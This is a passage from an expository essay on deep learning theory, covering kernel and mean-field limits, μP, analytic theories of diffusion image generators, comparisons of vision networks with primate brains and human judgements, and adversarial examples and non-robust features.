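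The theory also gives the order in which such a network learns. The labels split into components, each with its own strength λ in the kernel, and each training step multiplies the remaining error in a component by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate. With η = 0.01, the network learns 99 per cent of a component of strength 10 in 44 steps, and 99 per cent of one of strength 0.1 in about 4,600.

Between 2020 and 2023, several groups worked out how well the final answer does on new images. With n examples and no label noise, the share of a component that kernel regression learns is about

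λ / (λ + κ)

where κ is the number that makes these shares, added up over all components, equal n. In effect, n examples pay for n units of learning, and strong components are served first. Suppose there are 10 components of strength 1 and 10,000 of strength 0.0001. With 100 examples, κ comes to about 0.011, so the kernel learns 99 per cent of each strong component and less than 1 per cent of each weak one. If the right answer depends on the strong components, 100 examples are plenty. If it depends on the weak ones, the same 100 examples are nearly useless.

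Simon and colleagues report that predictions of this kind are accurate for any target function, provided that the theorist takes the structure of the inputs into account. The formula therefore needs measurements of the images and labels before it can predict test error. For networks of this type, it passes test 3.

Ordinary networks are not of this type, and they are more accurate on CIFAR-10. In 2019, Sanjeev Arora and colleagues computed the exact kernel of an infinitely wide convolutional network. It classified about 77 per cent of the test images correctly, about six percentage points fewer than a finite network of the same design trained without refinements such as batch normalisation. The ResNet-18 in the comparison of error bounds above, which had those refinements, classified 94.2 per cent correctly.

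### What a fixed kernel misses

The kernel is set by the network's random starting parameters, before any labels are used, and this limits what it can learn. Suppose each input is d bits, written as +1 or −1, and its label is the product of two of them. For d = 1,000 there are 499,500 possible pairs. Training the kernel on n examples always produces a combination of the n functions K(x, x₁) to K(x, xₙ), and these functions are the same whichever pair determines the label. The 499,500 products are uncorrelated with each other, so n functions can account for at most a share n/499,500 of each product, on average over the pairs. With 5,000 examples, that is about 1 per cent.

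This limit does not apply to a network whose first layer can change, because its units can align with the two bits that determine the label. Such a change in a network's internal representations during training is called feature learning. Telgarsky, in *Mathematical and sociological questions in LLM Theory, Deep Learning Theory*, credits Margalit Glasgow with a 2024 proof that a two-layer network trained by stochastic gradient descent solves the two-bit problem with fewer examples than its kernel needs. But the proof fails if the network has the usual starting weights, or if the label depends on three or more bits. Telgarsky lists the question as open for practical networks, shallow or deep. He also calls the kernel the only general tool available, so the best-developed theory of training describes networks that do not learn features.

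### The other wide limit

Dividing the network's output by N instead of √N brings feature learning back. If each unit's weights move by Δ, the N units together now change the output by only about Δ, so Δ has to be about 1 however wide the network is, and the units must change what they respond to.

| | Output divided by √N | Output divided by N |
|---|---|---|
| Movement of a unit's weights, N = 10,000 | about 0.01 | about 1 |
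| Movement of a unit's weights, N = 1,000,000 | about 0.001 | about 1 |
| Internal features | stay as they were | change with the data |

Several groups studied this second limit around 2018, mostly for networks with one intermediate layer. They called it the mean-field limit because it describes the population of units rather than each unit. Greg Yang and co-workers then extended it to networks of any depth. They proved that, as width grows, the features either become fixed during training or keep changing, under any scaling that keeps training stable and lets the network's output change. Their method for keeping the features changing is the maximal update parameterisation, or μP.

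μP has a practical use. The learning rate has to suit the network, and nobody can afford many full-sized trial runs of a very large one. Under the standard set-up, the best learning rate falls as a network gets wider, so trials on a small network give the wrong answer for a big one. The theory writes the learning rate as a constant multiplied by a power of the width, and it supplies the power. Experiments with transformers of different widths, trained on a collection of text, confirmed that the best constant then hardly changes. Engineers can find it on a small network and carry it over to a large one.

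Simon and colleagues note that the mathematics does not fully account for this success. The theorem describes networks as their width goes to infinity, but the width of real networks is far smaller than the number of examples they train on. How well the theorem applies to them therefore depends on how quickly the best values settle as width grows. The recipe also does not depend on the content of the data, so it cannot explain why a network generalises when trained on true labels but not on shuffled ones.

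The mean-field limit may help answer that question. In a comment on *the paper that killed deep learning theory*, a 2026 essay about the random-label experiment, the mathematician Dmitry Vaintrob describes unpublished work with Kaarel Hänni. They find that a mean-field network can generalise from a reasonable number of examples whenever a small circuit computes the right answer. Their result is for a Bayesian learner, which weighs all possible parameter settings by how well they fit the data. If one-way functions exist, the result cannot hold for gradient descent on every such circuit, because some small circuits contain a secret key that gradient descent could not feasibly find.

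### Why a perfect image generator would only copy

The most detailed predictions so far concern diffusion models that make pictures. Engineers train such a network to estimate a clean photograph from a noisy copy. To make a new picture, they start from pure noise and use the network to remove it a little at a time.

We can write down the best possible estimate. Suppose x is a noisy picture, the noise has variance σ² at each pixel, and the only pictures that exist are those in the training set. The best guess at the clean picture is an average of the training images, in which image φ counts in proportion to

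exp(−‖x − φ‖² / 2σ²)

where ‖x − φ‖² is the sum of the squared differences between the pixels. Say that x lies at squared distances of 100 and 110 from two training images. When σ² is 10, the nearer image counts 1.6 times as much as the other. When σ² has fallen to 1, it counts about 150 times as much. The picture then moves towards that image, which makes it count for still more. By the end, the picture is an exact copy.

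A diffusion model that learned its task perfectly would only reproduce its training images. Real models sometimes do this, but they mostly make new images. So they must be learning the task imperfectly, in a way that happens to give sensible results.

### Patch mosaics

In *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, Kamb and Ganguli (2024) asked what the best possible estimate is for a network under two restrictions, locality and translation symmetry. Locality means that the network's estimate for a pixel depends only on a patch around it. Translation symmetry means that if the noisy picture shifts, the estimate shifts with it. Convolutional networks have both properties, at least roughly.

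With translation symmetry alone, the model could only copy a training image to a different position. With locality alone, each part of the picture can follow a different training image, as long as it copies from the same place in that image. Combining the two gives the model much more freedom. For each pixel, it compares the surrounding patch with the patches at every position in every training image, which for CIFAR-10 makes 51.2 million patches. The formula is the same as before, except that patches replace whole images.

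Kamb and Ganguli proved that when this process settles, every pixel exactly equals the central pixel of the training patch that its own surroundings most resemble. The simplest case is a training set of two pictures, one all black and one all white, with patches of 3 by 3 pixels. The finished pictures contain only black and white pixels, and each pixel has the same colour as the majority of its patch. Vertical stripes meet this condition if every stripe is at least two pixels wide. If the picture is 32 pixels wide and its edges wrap around, the two training images can produce nearly five million such stripe patterns.

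To test the formula, Kamb and Ganguli gave it the same starting noise as a trained network and compared the two finished pictures pixel by pixel. The table shows the median r², the share of the variation in pixel values that the formula accounts for. A U-Net is a convolutional network that shrinks the picture and then enlarges it, so its units can use information from the whole picture.

| Training images | ResNet | U-Net |
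|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| CelebA (faces, 32 by 32 pixels) | 0.96 | 0.90 |

The figure for U-Nets on faces comes from the version with only locality, which fitted better in that case. For CIFAR-10, the paper's abstract gives a higher value, 0.95, for the best model.

A formula with no trained weights predicts individual pictures that nobody has photographed, and no theorem about photographs comes close to this. On clothing, the trained networks sometimes made trousers with three legs or tops with three arms, and the formula made the same mistakes from the same noise. These mistakes occur because the patches in the last stages are less than about five pixels wide, so one side of the picture develops into a trouser leg without any information about how many legs there are elsewhere.

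The formula's patch size comes from the trained network. Kamb and Ganguli measured how large an area each network uses at each stage, found that it shrinks as the noise decreases, and set the patch size to match. This is only one number per stage, compared with the millions of weights in the network, but it means the prediction is not made entirely in advance.

They also tried a harder case, a U-Net with attention layers, which let distant parts of a picture influence each other. The formula's median r² on 100 images was 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the rule that only copies. In the largest group of these pictures, the formula produced a mosaic of patches, while the trained network turned much the same mosaic into a coherent object, often with a smoother background. The theory predicts the texture and layout but not what makes the object recognizable as an animal or a car.

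Researchers have since extended the formula. *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections* (2026) puts several patch-based rules into one framework and matches trained generators more closely on three collections of natural images. *A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (2026) applies the same reasoning to pictures whose pixels take one of K fixed values, and finds that the explanation weakens when K is large and the training set is small. With two values, a 3 by 3 patch has only 512 possible patterns, and a small training set will contain most of them. With 256 values, there are about 5 × 10²¹ patterns, so few patches have a good match outside the image they came from.

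This result can be read as support for both views. Locality and translation symmetry are short, general principles, and a mathematician derived the rest. But the mosaic formula, though short, works by comparing a new case with stored examples, much as Hasson and colleagues describe direct fit, and it needs every patch of the training set to run. *Information Spreading in Diffusion Models from Effective Field Theory* (2026) accepts the formula as, in a sense, an exact solution, but seeks a simpler description in which the complexity of the training data enters only through a few parameters. That would count as a short description under test 5.

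### Where locality comes from

Kamb and Ganguli attributed locality to the design of convolutional networks. Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, traced it to the photographs instead. They looked at the best denoiser that is only allowed to take weighted sums of pixels, known as the Wiener filter. It splits the picture into the principal directions along which the training images vary. If the images have variance λ along a direction and the noise has variance σ², the filter keeps a share

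λ / (λ + σ²)

of what it finds there. When σ² is 1, it keeps 99 per cent of a direction with variance 100 and 1 per cent of a direction with variance 0.01.

This filter is local on ordinary photographs even though it has no architecture. If the statistics are the same at every position, the principal directions are waves. When there is a lot of noise, only the coarse waves are strong enough to survive, so the filter averages over a wide area. As the noise falls, finer waves come through and the area shrinks. Since the power of photographs falls roughly as the inverse square of the frequency, halving σ should halve the width of the area. Kamb and Ganguli had to measure how the patch shrinks in trained networks, but for this filter the general trend follows from the spectrum.

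Centred portraits make a good test because the eyes are always in the same two places and vary together. Lukoianov and colleagues found that denoisers trained on such portraits were not local, since their estimate for one eye depended on the other. On CIFAR-10, whose pictures have similar statistics everywhere, the denoisers followed a simple local pattern. Networks of different designs followed the same patterns. A denoising formula built on the training images' statistics matched a deep network better than earlier formulas with hand-chosen patches.

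The earlier results fit this account fairly well. The U-Net could always have used the whole picture, but it behaved locally on CIFAR-10 and used absolute position on faces. The ResNet is an exception, since its design limited it to at most 17 by 17 pixels at a time. So the architecture can impose locality, but a network without that constraint seems to learn the degree of locality that suits the images.

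If the data determine the result, separate training sets of the same kind should produce the same generator. Zahra Kadkhodaie and colleagues tested this by training two networks on sets of photographs with no image in common. Once the sets were large enough, the two networks produced nearly the same picture from the same noise, and the picture was not a copy of anything in either set. Simon and colleagues describe a similar finding in which two different architectures, transformers and U-Nets, generated nearly identical images after training on the same data.

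Part of the reason may be simple. In the Kempner Institute's *The Hidden Linear Structure in Diffusion Models*, a Wiener-type formula links the starting noise directly to the finished image. The amount of each feature in the image equals the starting noise's alignment with that feature, multiplied by a factor set by how much the feature varies in the data. Two large sets of photographs from the same source have nearly the same variances, so the formula gives nearly the same pictures for both when the starting noise is the same. *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models* (2026) studies this agreement mathematically.

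This bears on test 4. If the training set is large enough, the particular photographs in it make little difference to such a generator, so what it has learned must be something the two sets share. Supporters of the structural view would hope for this, but a shared regularity can still be too complicated to write down.

### The dispute of 2026

The learning mechanics paper appeared in April 2026. *Quick Paper Review*, a sceptical response on the forum LessWrong, praises the paper as an overview but finds its title unproven. The reviewer argues that theorists have mostly explained things engineers already knew. The one exception the reviewer allows is the rules for scaling learning rates, though the reviewer adds that engineers could have found these by experiment or from a toy model. The reviewer's more basic complaint is that learning mechanics does not try to discover which algorithm a particular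 network has learned, so it could never be used to audit one. In a comment elsewhere, the same reviewer wrote that learning mechanics had "dropped the level of ambition so much as to be uninteresting".

Simon and colleagues answer some of this in the paper. They compare learning mechanics to physics, mechanistic interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's behaviour to psychology, and they expect to need all three. They do not expect to explain a large language model soon. In the meantime, they hope for "local theories" of particular pieces, such as the learning rate, that are useful without a theory of the whole. They also point out that deep learning's success is recent and that major sciences took decades to develop.

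Vaintrob defended theory by comparing it to the physics of the early twentieth century, when each tool could explain only a tiny part of the sun but giving up on the tools would have been a mistake. The reviewer replied that physicists of that time already knew what the sun was made of and where its energy came from. Deep learning theory offers laws relating size to performance, but only a rudimentary account of how training produces capable networks.

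*Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)* partly retracts the review, which had appeared a few days earlier. The reviewer had thought of μP as the work of one brilliant person, Greg Yang, but then learned that it built on earlier work at Google Brain on how signals pass through random networks, which already contained special cases of Yang's main theorem. The reviewer now credits the field with at least one tradition that builds on its own results and has made predictions that were confirmed in practice, but still considers it far from an established theory of why training generalises, why some architectures work and which features a network learns.

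The complaint about mechanism is fair for μP and the curvature law, but not for small image generators. For those, the formula identifies which training patches each pixel came from, without anyone examining the trained network's internals. The formula covers only small pictures and networks without attention, and nobody has an equally exact account of a network that recognises objects.

Another commenter concluded from the same record that, since sophisticated theories of the learning process have had so much trouble with the largest models, the complexity must lie in the data, and theorists should study that. Anyone can tell that writing Ruby is more like writing Python than like designing a jet turbine, but the commenter doubts that we could work this out in a principled way from the three loss functions alone. The reviewer was not persuaded. Under the no-free-lunch theorem, generalisation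 depends on the learner as well as the data, since a rock cannot generalise from any data, and perhaps neither side has an adequate explanation.

Simon and colleagues list a theory of data among their open problems, asking whether a model with a few free parameters, fitted to a dataset, could capture the structure that networks use. In *thoughts on learning mechanics*, a sympathetic researcher within the programme reports not having seen a satisfying theory of this kind. The closest candidate mentioned is the single-index model, in which the right answer depends on one weighted sum of the inputs. Theorists know a good deal about how hard such functions are to learn, but Minsky and Papert's objection to the perceptron also applies to this model.

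## How much of the success is agreement with human perception?

A theory of the data for a perceptual task has to describe people as well as photographs, because people supply the answers. A network could succeed by fitting those answers, including people's habits and mistakes, and it could also reach them the way a person does. There is strong evidence that networks fit human answers. The evidence that they also work as people do looked promising in 2014 but has weakened since.

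### What a label records

ImageNet's organisers searched the web for one category at a time, then asked online workers only to confirm whether each picture contained it. A photograph of a laptop on a desk would therefore be labelled "laptop" or "desk" depending on which search found it. Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues estimated in 2020 that more than a fifth of ImageNet's images contain objects from several of its classes.

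Let p(y | x) be the probability that this procedure gives label y to picture x. Then

best possible accuracy = average, over all pictures x, of the largest p(y | x)

If the searches split 60 to 40 between "laptop" and "desk" for pictures that show both, no network can get more than 60 per cent of those pictures right. A theory that mentions only images does not include p(y | x), so it cannot predict this ceiling, let alone how close a network will come to it. This omission matters a great deal for the last few points of accuracy, which now separate the best networks, but hardly at all for a clear photograph of a single bus, which almost any procedure would label "bus".

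In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected a new test set by repeating the ImageNet procedure as faithfully as they could. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioral Models of Human Visual Perception?* (Wichmann and Geirhos, 2023) reports that networks' accuracy dropped by 10 to 12 per cent on the new set. But when Recht and colleagues kept only pictures that nearly every worker had accepted, networks scored about two points higher than on the original test set. An accuracy figure therefore depends on how the organisers chose the pictures. This doesn't show that networks had learned the workers' habits, because pictures that people agree about are probably also easier.

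In 2020, Lucas Beyer and colleagues collected new labels for ImageNet's validation images, allowing several per picture. The best networks' answers matched the new labels better than the original labels did, so the networks had avoided some of the mistakes in the labeling they learned from. Volkov and colleagues found that EVA-02 repeats many of the original mistakes. Both findings are possible because random slips in the training labels tend to cancel out, but if workers regularly confuse two similar breeds of dog, a network can learn that confusion.

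### Better classifiers predicted neurons better

A network trained only on human answers might still come to work like a brain. Yamins, Hong and colleagues tested this in *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex* (2014), using recordings from 168 sites in the inferior temporal cortex (IT) of two macaques. IT is the last stage of the pathway that monkeys and people use to recognise objects. The monkeys saw 5,760 realistic computer-made pictures of objects from eight categories, such as boats, faces and tables, on unrelated backgrounds.

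To compare a network with the monkeys, Yamins and colleagues fitted a weighted sum of its outputs to each site's responses:

predicted response = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₖuₖ

Here the u's are the network's outputs for a picture, and the w's are the weights that best fit the site's responses to a sample of the pictures. The same weights are then used to predict the site's responses to other pictures. The score is the share of the variation in those responses that the prediction accounts for, adjusted for the small differences in a site's response each time the monkey sees the same picture.

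They began with about 2,000 small convolutional networks that had randomly chosen settings, such as the number of layers. Networks that classified the objects better also tended to predict IT better, with a correlation of 0.55. For another 2,000 or so, a search procedure adjusted the settings to improve classification, without any neural data. The correlation rose to 0.78, and the best classifiers predicted IT as well as networks selected to predict it.

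They then built a larger network, which matched human accuracy on the task. It accounted for 48.5 per cent of the explainable variation in IT, about twice as much as the best earlier model. Its second-to-last layer accounted for 51.7 per cent of that in V4, the area that supplies most of IT's input.

Agreement on the labels cannot explain all of this. Yamins and colleagues also tested an imaginary observer who knew every picture's category. The observer's answers predicted IT much worse than the network did, and they accounted for almost nothing in V4. The network's intermediate steps therefore resembled the brain's in some way beyond giving the same answers.

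### Measuring how alike two pictures look

Features from trained networks are also good at predicting which pictures people find similar. Engineers need such predictions to judge, for example, how much a compression method damages a photograph. The distance between two pictures' pixel values is a poor guide, because it can be large for a small sideways shift that people barely notice and small for a slight blur that they easily see.

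In 2018, Richard Zhang and colleagues collected about 484,000 human judgements to compare such measures. Each person saw a small patch of a photograph and two altered versions of it, and chose the version that looked more like the original. The researchers then passed the patches through a network and added up the squared differences between the original's values and each altered version's in several layers. The network's prediction was the version with the smaller total.

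Two people made the same choice about 74 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50 per cent. Pixel distance agreed with a person's choice about 63 per cent of the time, only slightly more often than elaborate formulas engineers had designed for the purpose. Standard networks trained to classify ImageNet agreed 67 to 69 per cent of the time, closing roughly half of the gap between pixel distance and human agreement.

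Networks trained without human labels did nearly as well. So a network can acquire much of this agreement from photographs alone, and human judgments of similarity must partly reflect regularities in those photographs.

### The neural match stops improving

Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, tested 135 networks and found that the correlation of 2014 reversed among accurate ones, where higher ImageNet accuracy went with a worse model of the brain. One network with an ImageNet accuracy of 74.3 per cent predicted IT neurons as well as another with 84.9 per cent.

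Their recordings also suggested a possible reason. The experimenters showed each picture in many positions to map how strongly a neuron responded to each part of it. The neurons responded strongly to faces, to other objects and to things that usually accompany faces, but in highly accurate networks, the units that fitted the neurons best responded strongly to backgrounds. This evidence is narrow because it comes from 14 pictures per monkey and 95 neurons in areas chosen for their response to faces.

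Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, found the same reversal on Brain-Score, a public benchmark for models of the brain. Scores rose with ImageNet accuracy up to about 70 per cent, where networks accounted for about half the variation in IT, and fell beyond that. They also tested several hundred networks on a version of ImageNet that accepts every correct label for a picture. Of these, 111 were within the range of human accuracy and four exceeded it. One of those four, EVA-02, predicted IT no better than a small network from 2019.

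Other researchers found a plateau instead of a fall. Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, trained more than 600 networks themselves, varying the architecture, the size and the number of images in a controlled way. They compared the networks with neurons in four visual areas and with primates' recognition behaviour, then fitted curves to the results. If C is the computation spent on training, in units of 10 trillion operations, the curves are

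neural match = 0.48 − 0.55 C^(−0.16)

behavioural match = 1 − 1.4 C^(−0.06)

A perfect match would score 1. Under this formula, the neural match never exceeds 0.48, however much computation is used. The behavioural match, which compares the mix-ups that networks and primates make on 240 pictures, approaches 1, but the exponent is so small that halving the remaining distance takes 2^(1/0.06), or about 100,000, times as much computation. The prediction of perfect agreement is therefore an extrapolation that nobody could check.

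The plateau has since held up on a broader range of data. *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf, 2026) used eight collections of recordings, from electrodes in monkeys and from several kinds of human brain scan. More accurate networks still predicted the recordings somewhat better on average, but the gains shrank among the most accurate networks. Networks of different designs scored very differently after training on few images but similarly after training on many.

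A plateau in the neural match seems better supported than a decline, because it appears both in controlled training and across species and recording methods. Linsley and colleagues compared networks built with different data and training recipes, and those differences might affect the fit. Either way, recognition has kept improving since 2014 without a comparable improvement in the neural match.

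Part of the shortfall may come from the fitting method. When Gokce and colleagues used more recordings to fit the weighted sums, the scores rose steadily, and for four of the collections the fitted curves approached a perfect score. A low score can therefore mean there were too few recordings to find the right weights, even if the network contains the right features.

### Do networks and people fail on the same pictures?

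Two observers with the same accuracy can still make quite different mistakes. Researchers measure this with error consistency:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Two observers agree on a picture, in the sense used here, when both are right or both are wrong. Suppose each is right 80 per cent of the time. If their errors are unrelated, both are right on 64 per cent of pictures and both wrong on 4 per cent, so they agree on 68 per cent by chance. If they actually agree on 84 per cent, κ is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or 0.5.

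Wichmann and Geirhos describe an experiment that compared 52 networks with 90 people on 17 sets of unusual or distorted pictures. People agreed well with each other about which pictures were hard. Even the best networks' error consistency with people was only about half of that between people, although two networks had overtaken people in overall accuracy. Gokce and Schrimpf compared patterns of confusion on ordinary test pictures and found that networks matched people better as scale increased. The two results are compatible because the match in behaviour can improve with scale and still be far from human.

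People also differ from networks in the parts of a picture they rely on. In an online game called ClickMe, players marked the regions they thought would help a network recognise the object. The 2025 paper by Linsley and colleagues compares these regions with the pixels that most affected each network's decision. The best match came from a network trained to resist adversarial examples, which captured about half the variation in the players' markings. More accurate networks matched people much less well, and some relied on backgrounds or text in the image. The markings show what people consider important, which may not be exactly what their visual systems use.

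### Pictures that only a network confuses

Two lights with different mixtures of wavelengths can look like the same yellow because they excite the eye's three kinds of colour receptor equally. Vision scientists call such a pair metamers. Networks must have metamers too. A late layer may contain only a few thousand numbers, far fewer than the picture, so many different pictures produce the same values there. If a network ignored only what people ignore when they name an object, people would give all these pictures the same name.

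Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, tested whether networks and people treat the same inputs as equivalent. They recorded the values that a photograph produced in one layer of a network. Then they started from random noise and used gradient descent to change the noise, keeping the network fixed, until the noise produced nearly the same values in that layer. All later layers also gave nearly the same values, so the network assigned the altered noise to the photograph's category.

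People sorted the resulting pictures into 16 categories. They recognised most of the pictures made from early layers, which closely resembled the original photographs. They did little better than guessing on pictures made from the last layers of all ten standard networks, and many of these pictures still looked like noise. The same happened with two networks that recognise spoken words, whose late-layer metamers sounded like noise to listeners.

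Neither training without labels nor a method that makes networks rely less on texture solved the problem. Training on adversarial examples made the metamers easier to recognise, but metamers from late layers remained harder to recognise than ordinary photographs or sounds. Networks also failed to recognise many of each other's metamers. Other networks recognised most of the metamers that people recognised.

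Each network therefore ignores some differences that neither people nor other networks ignore. This is surprising because separately trained image generators can produce nearly the same pictures. The photographs and labels evidently do not determine everything a classifier learns to ignore, so a theory based on them alone would not explain all of it.

Each person may also have private metamers. Feather and colleagues cannot rule this out directly, because nobody can run gradient descent on a human brain. But they point out that changes to training and design made networks' private metamers less common, so a recognition system need not have so many.

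### Does a good prediction test a hypothesis?

Feather and colleagues also found that a network's score for predicting brain responses was a poor guide to how recognisable its metamers were. Psychologists had already objected to such scores on more general grounds. The claim that networks are the best models of biological vision rests on their being the most accurate classifiers of photographs and the best predictors of human errors and brain responses. In *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2022) argue that these comparisons do not test any hypothesis about which features produce a good prediction.

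Suppose a neuron responds to a cat's outline and a network's unit responds to its fur. Outline and fur nearly always appear together in photographs, so the unit would predict the neuron very well. To detect the difference, a researcher has to change the outline and keep the fur. Bowers and colleagues want theorists to build models that explain the results of such controlled experiments. They argue that networks currently explain almost no findings from psychological research.

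Several researchers replied when the journal published the critique. Op de Beeck and Bracci (2023) defended networks as a general framework that can represent much of human cognition, while researchers continue to study individual effects. Linsley and Serre (2023), in *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data*, attributed the networks' problems to their training data and learning algorithms. Summerfield and Thompson (2023), in *Thinking beyond the ventral stream*, accepted that networks often miss known facts about perception. They proposed giving networks tasks closer to those that vision evolved for, such as understanding scenes and preparing skilled action.

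Wichmann and Geirhos accept much of the evidence against networks but do not share the pessimism. They call networks "promising" but not yet adequate models of how people recognise objects. They separate two aims that people in the dispute tend to mix, predicting behaviour and explaining it. On standard photographs, networks predict behaviour better than any earlier model, but they are among the hardest models to understand. Wichmann and Geirhos also warn that the failure of a few particular networks cannot prove that no network will succeed.

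They allow that a simple model of vision may not exist, quoting the neuroscientist Santiago Ramón y Cajal, who wrote that nature "seems unaware of our intellectual need for convenience and unity". If that is true of object recognition, the empirical view would apply to brains as well as to networks.

Bowers and colleagues are right that a high score is weak evidence of a shared mechanism, and the metamers support this. But researchers can design comparisons with the brain to test hypotheses. Yamins and colleagues used their imaginary observer to rule out the idea that IT merely encodes the category. Researchers can also change how they train a network and measure whether its match to the brain improves.

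### Training networks on human judgements

In a 2023 study, Linsley and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind. They trained six networks on ImageNet with an added penalty, which grew as the pixels that mattered to the network diverged from the regions marked by ClickMe players. Players had marked 200,000 of the images. The six networks predicted the responses of IT neurons significantly better than any other network tested. They included both convolutional networks and networks with attention, so the earlier mismatch had come more from training than from architecture.

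Other researchers have used similarity judgements. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2025) starts from a difference in how people and networks organise what they see. People make fine distinctions, such as between two breeds of dog, and broad ones, such as between living things and objects, but networks do not capture all of these levels well.

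Muttenthaler and colleagues trained a teacher network to imitate people's judgements of which pictures are alike, then adjusted large pretrained networks so that their representations took on the teacher's structure. This let a limited set of human judgements influence training on far more pictures than people had judged. The adjusted networks predicted people's choices better, including on a new set of judgements covering several levels from fine to broad, and better reflected people's uncertainty. They also did better on a range of ordinary machine-learning tasks and handled unfamiliar kinds of picture better. The human judgements therefore gave the networks useful information that they had not learned from their original training data.

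However, people's judgements of similarity depend on context. Two animals may look alike when shown with a car but different when shown with a third animal. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) reports that a network matches people's judgements better when its comparisons take context into account.

Training on brain recordings has achieved less. Gokce and colleagues trained networks to predict recordings and classify ImageNet images at the same time. For a small image transformer, the average neural match rose from 0.529 to 0.535, while ImageNet accuracy fell from 78.3 to 76.9 per cent. The gain usually carried over to other collections of recordings, even those from other kinds of scanner, and it grew with the number of recordings, with no sign yet of a limit. So the plateau is at least partly due to the usual training data, and more neural data may raise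 it.

### What success owes to human judgement

Test 4 is whether success follows the match to human judgement and falls when someone breaks that match. Some of the success at the top of the ImageNet rankings plainly does. At least about three of EVA-02's 91.3 points come from repeating the mistaken labels that Volkov and colleagues found. A network that recognised every object but had not learned these labelling habits would lose those points.

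At three points out of 91, the labellers' mistakes account for little of the total. Most labels record something that nearly everyone agrees on, and networks can find many of the same divisions without labels. The nearest-neighbour rule on DINOv2's features worked because the network already placed pictures from the same group near each other, so the labels only had to name the groups. This favours the structural view, but it doesn't show whether anyone can describe the groups briefly.

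Human choices can still enter through the photographs. People decide what to photograph and usually put it in the middle of the frame and in focus. A network trained without labels learns from millions of these decisions. To measure their effect, researchers would have to compare that network with one trained on pictures nobody framed, such as those from a camera that runs all day.

Evidence about how networks reach their answers goes against the stronger claim that they succeed because they see as people do. Recognition improved for years while networks' match to brain activity stayed flat or fell, and the most accurate networks relied on parts of the picture that people considered unimportant. A network can therefore agree with people without working as they do, probably because a photograph contains many clues that are each enough to label it, as Ramesh and colleagues found. Human-like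 processing may still help, since the networks that Muttenthaler and colleagues adjusted became both more human-like and more capable.

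## What do errors on altered images reveal?

If a photograph contains many clues that are each enough to label it, a network may depend on clues that people never notice. Researchers can test this by altering those clues while keeping the picture looking the same. In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues found adversarial examples for deep networks, which are inputs altered slightly, often invisibly to people, so that a network misclassifies them. These errors are more informative than failures on strange inputs because the altered picture still looks like an ordinary photograph.

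### How an attack works

An attacker uses a gradient, as training does, but keeps the parameters fixed and changes the picture. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, describe the usual method, which repeats this step:

new δ = clip(δ + α · sign(∇L))

Here δ lists the changes made so far to the picture's values, and ∇L lists how steeply the loss would rise with a small increase in each value. The sign function keeps only the direction, +1 or −1. The step size α might be 2/255, and clip cuts any change that exceeds a limit back to that limit. The limit is usually 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so a limit of 8/255 lets each value change by at most 8, or about 3 per cent of the range.

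The direction of the changes to an image matters far more than their size. Suppose a network's score were a weighted sum of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, with every weight either 0.01 or −0.01. Moving each value up or down by 8/255 at random would typically shift the score by about 0.017. Moving each value by the same amount in the direction of its weight's sign would shift the score by 0.96, about 55 times as much. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues proposed in 2014 that real networks are vulnerable to such changes because they behave much like these sums.

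RobustBench, a public ranking of networks by their resistance to attack, includes an ordinary network for comparison. This network labels 94.78 per cent of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, but 0.0 per cent after an attack that changes each pixel value by at most 8/255 of its full range.

### Training on labels that look wrong

Many researchers regarded adversarial examples as flaws caused by limited data or the oddities of high-dimensional space. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) tested another explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. For each training picture, they chose a wrong class, changed the picture slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class, and replaced the correct label with the wrong one. To a person, the new training set was full of mistakes, such as a picture of a cat labeled "deer". The team then trained a fresh network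 on this set and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

They did this for CIFAR-10 and for ImageNet photographs sorted into a few broad classes. The table shows the percentage accuracy on ordinary test images.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Broad ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Altered pictures, wrong class chosen at random | 63.3 | 87.9 |
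| Altered pictures, wrong class fixed by the true class | 43.7 | 64.4 |

The last row is the most surprising. If every cat in the training set has the label "deer", a network that learns from the visible animal will classify cats as deer and get every test image wrong. The network in the last row scored 43.7 per cent on CIFAR-10, where guessing would score 10. It must have learned from the alterations, even though the visible animals predicted the training labels just as reliably. The alterations that made the original network classify images as deer evidently resemble faint patterns in real photographs of deer.

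Ilyas and colleagues call these patterns non-robust features. Suppose there are two classes, labeled y = +1 and y = −1. A feature f assigns a number to each picture x. It is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero, and robust if that average stays above zero when an attacker makes the worst allowed change to every picture. A non-robust feature is useful but not robust.

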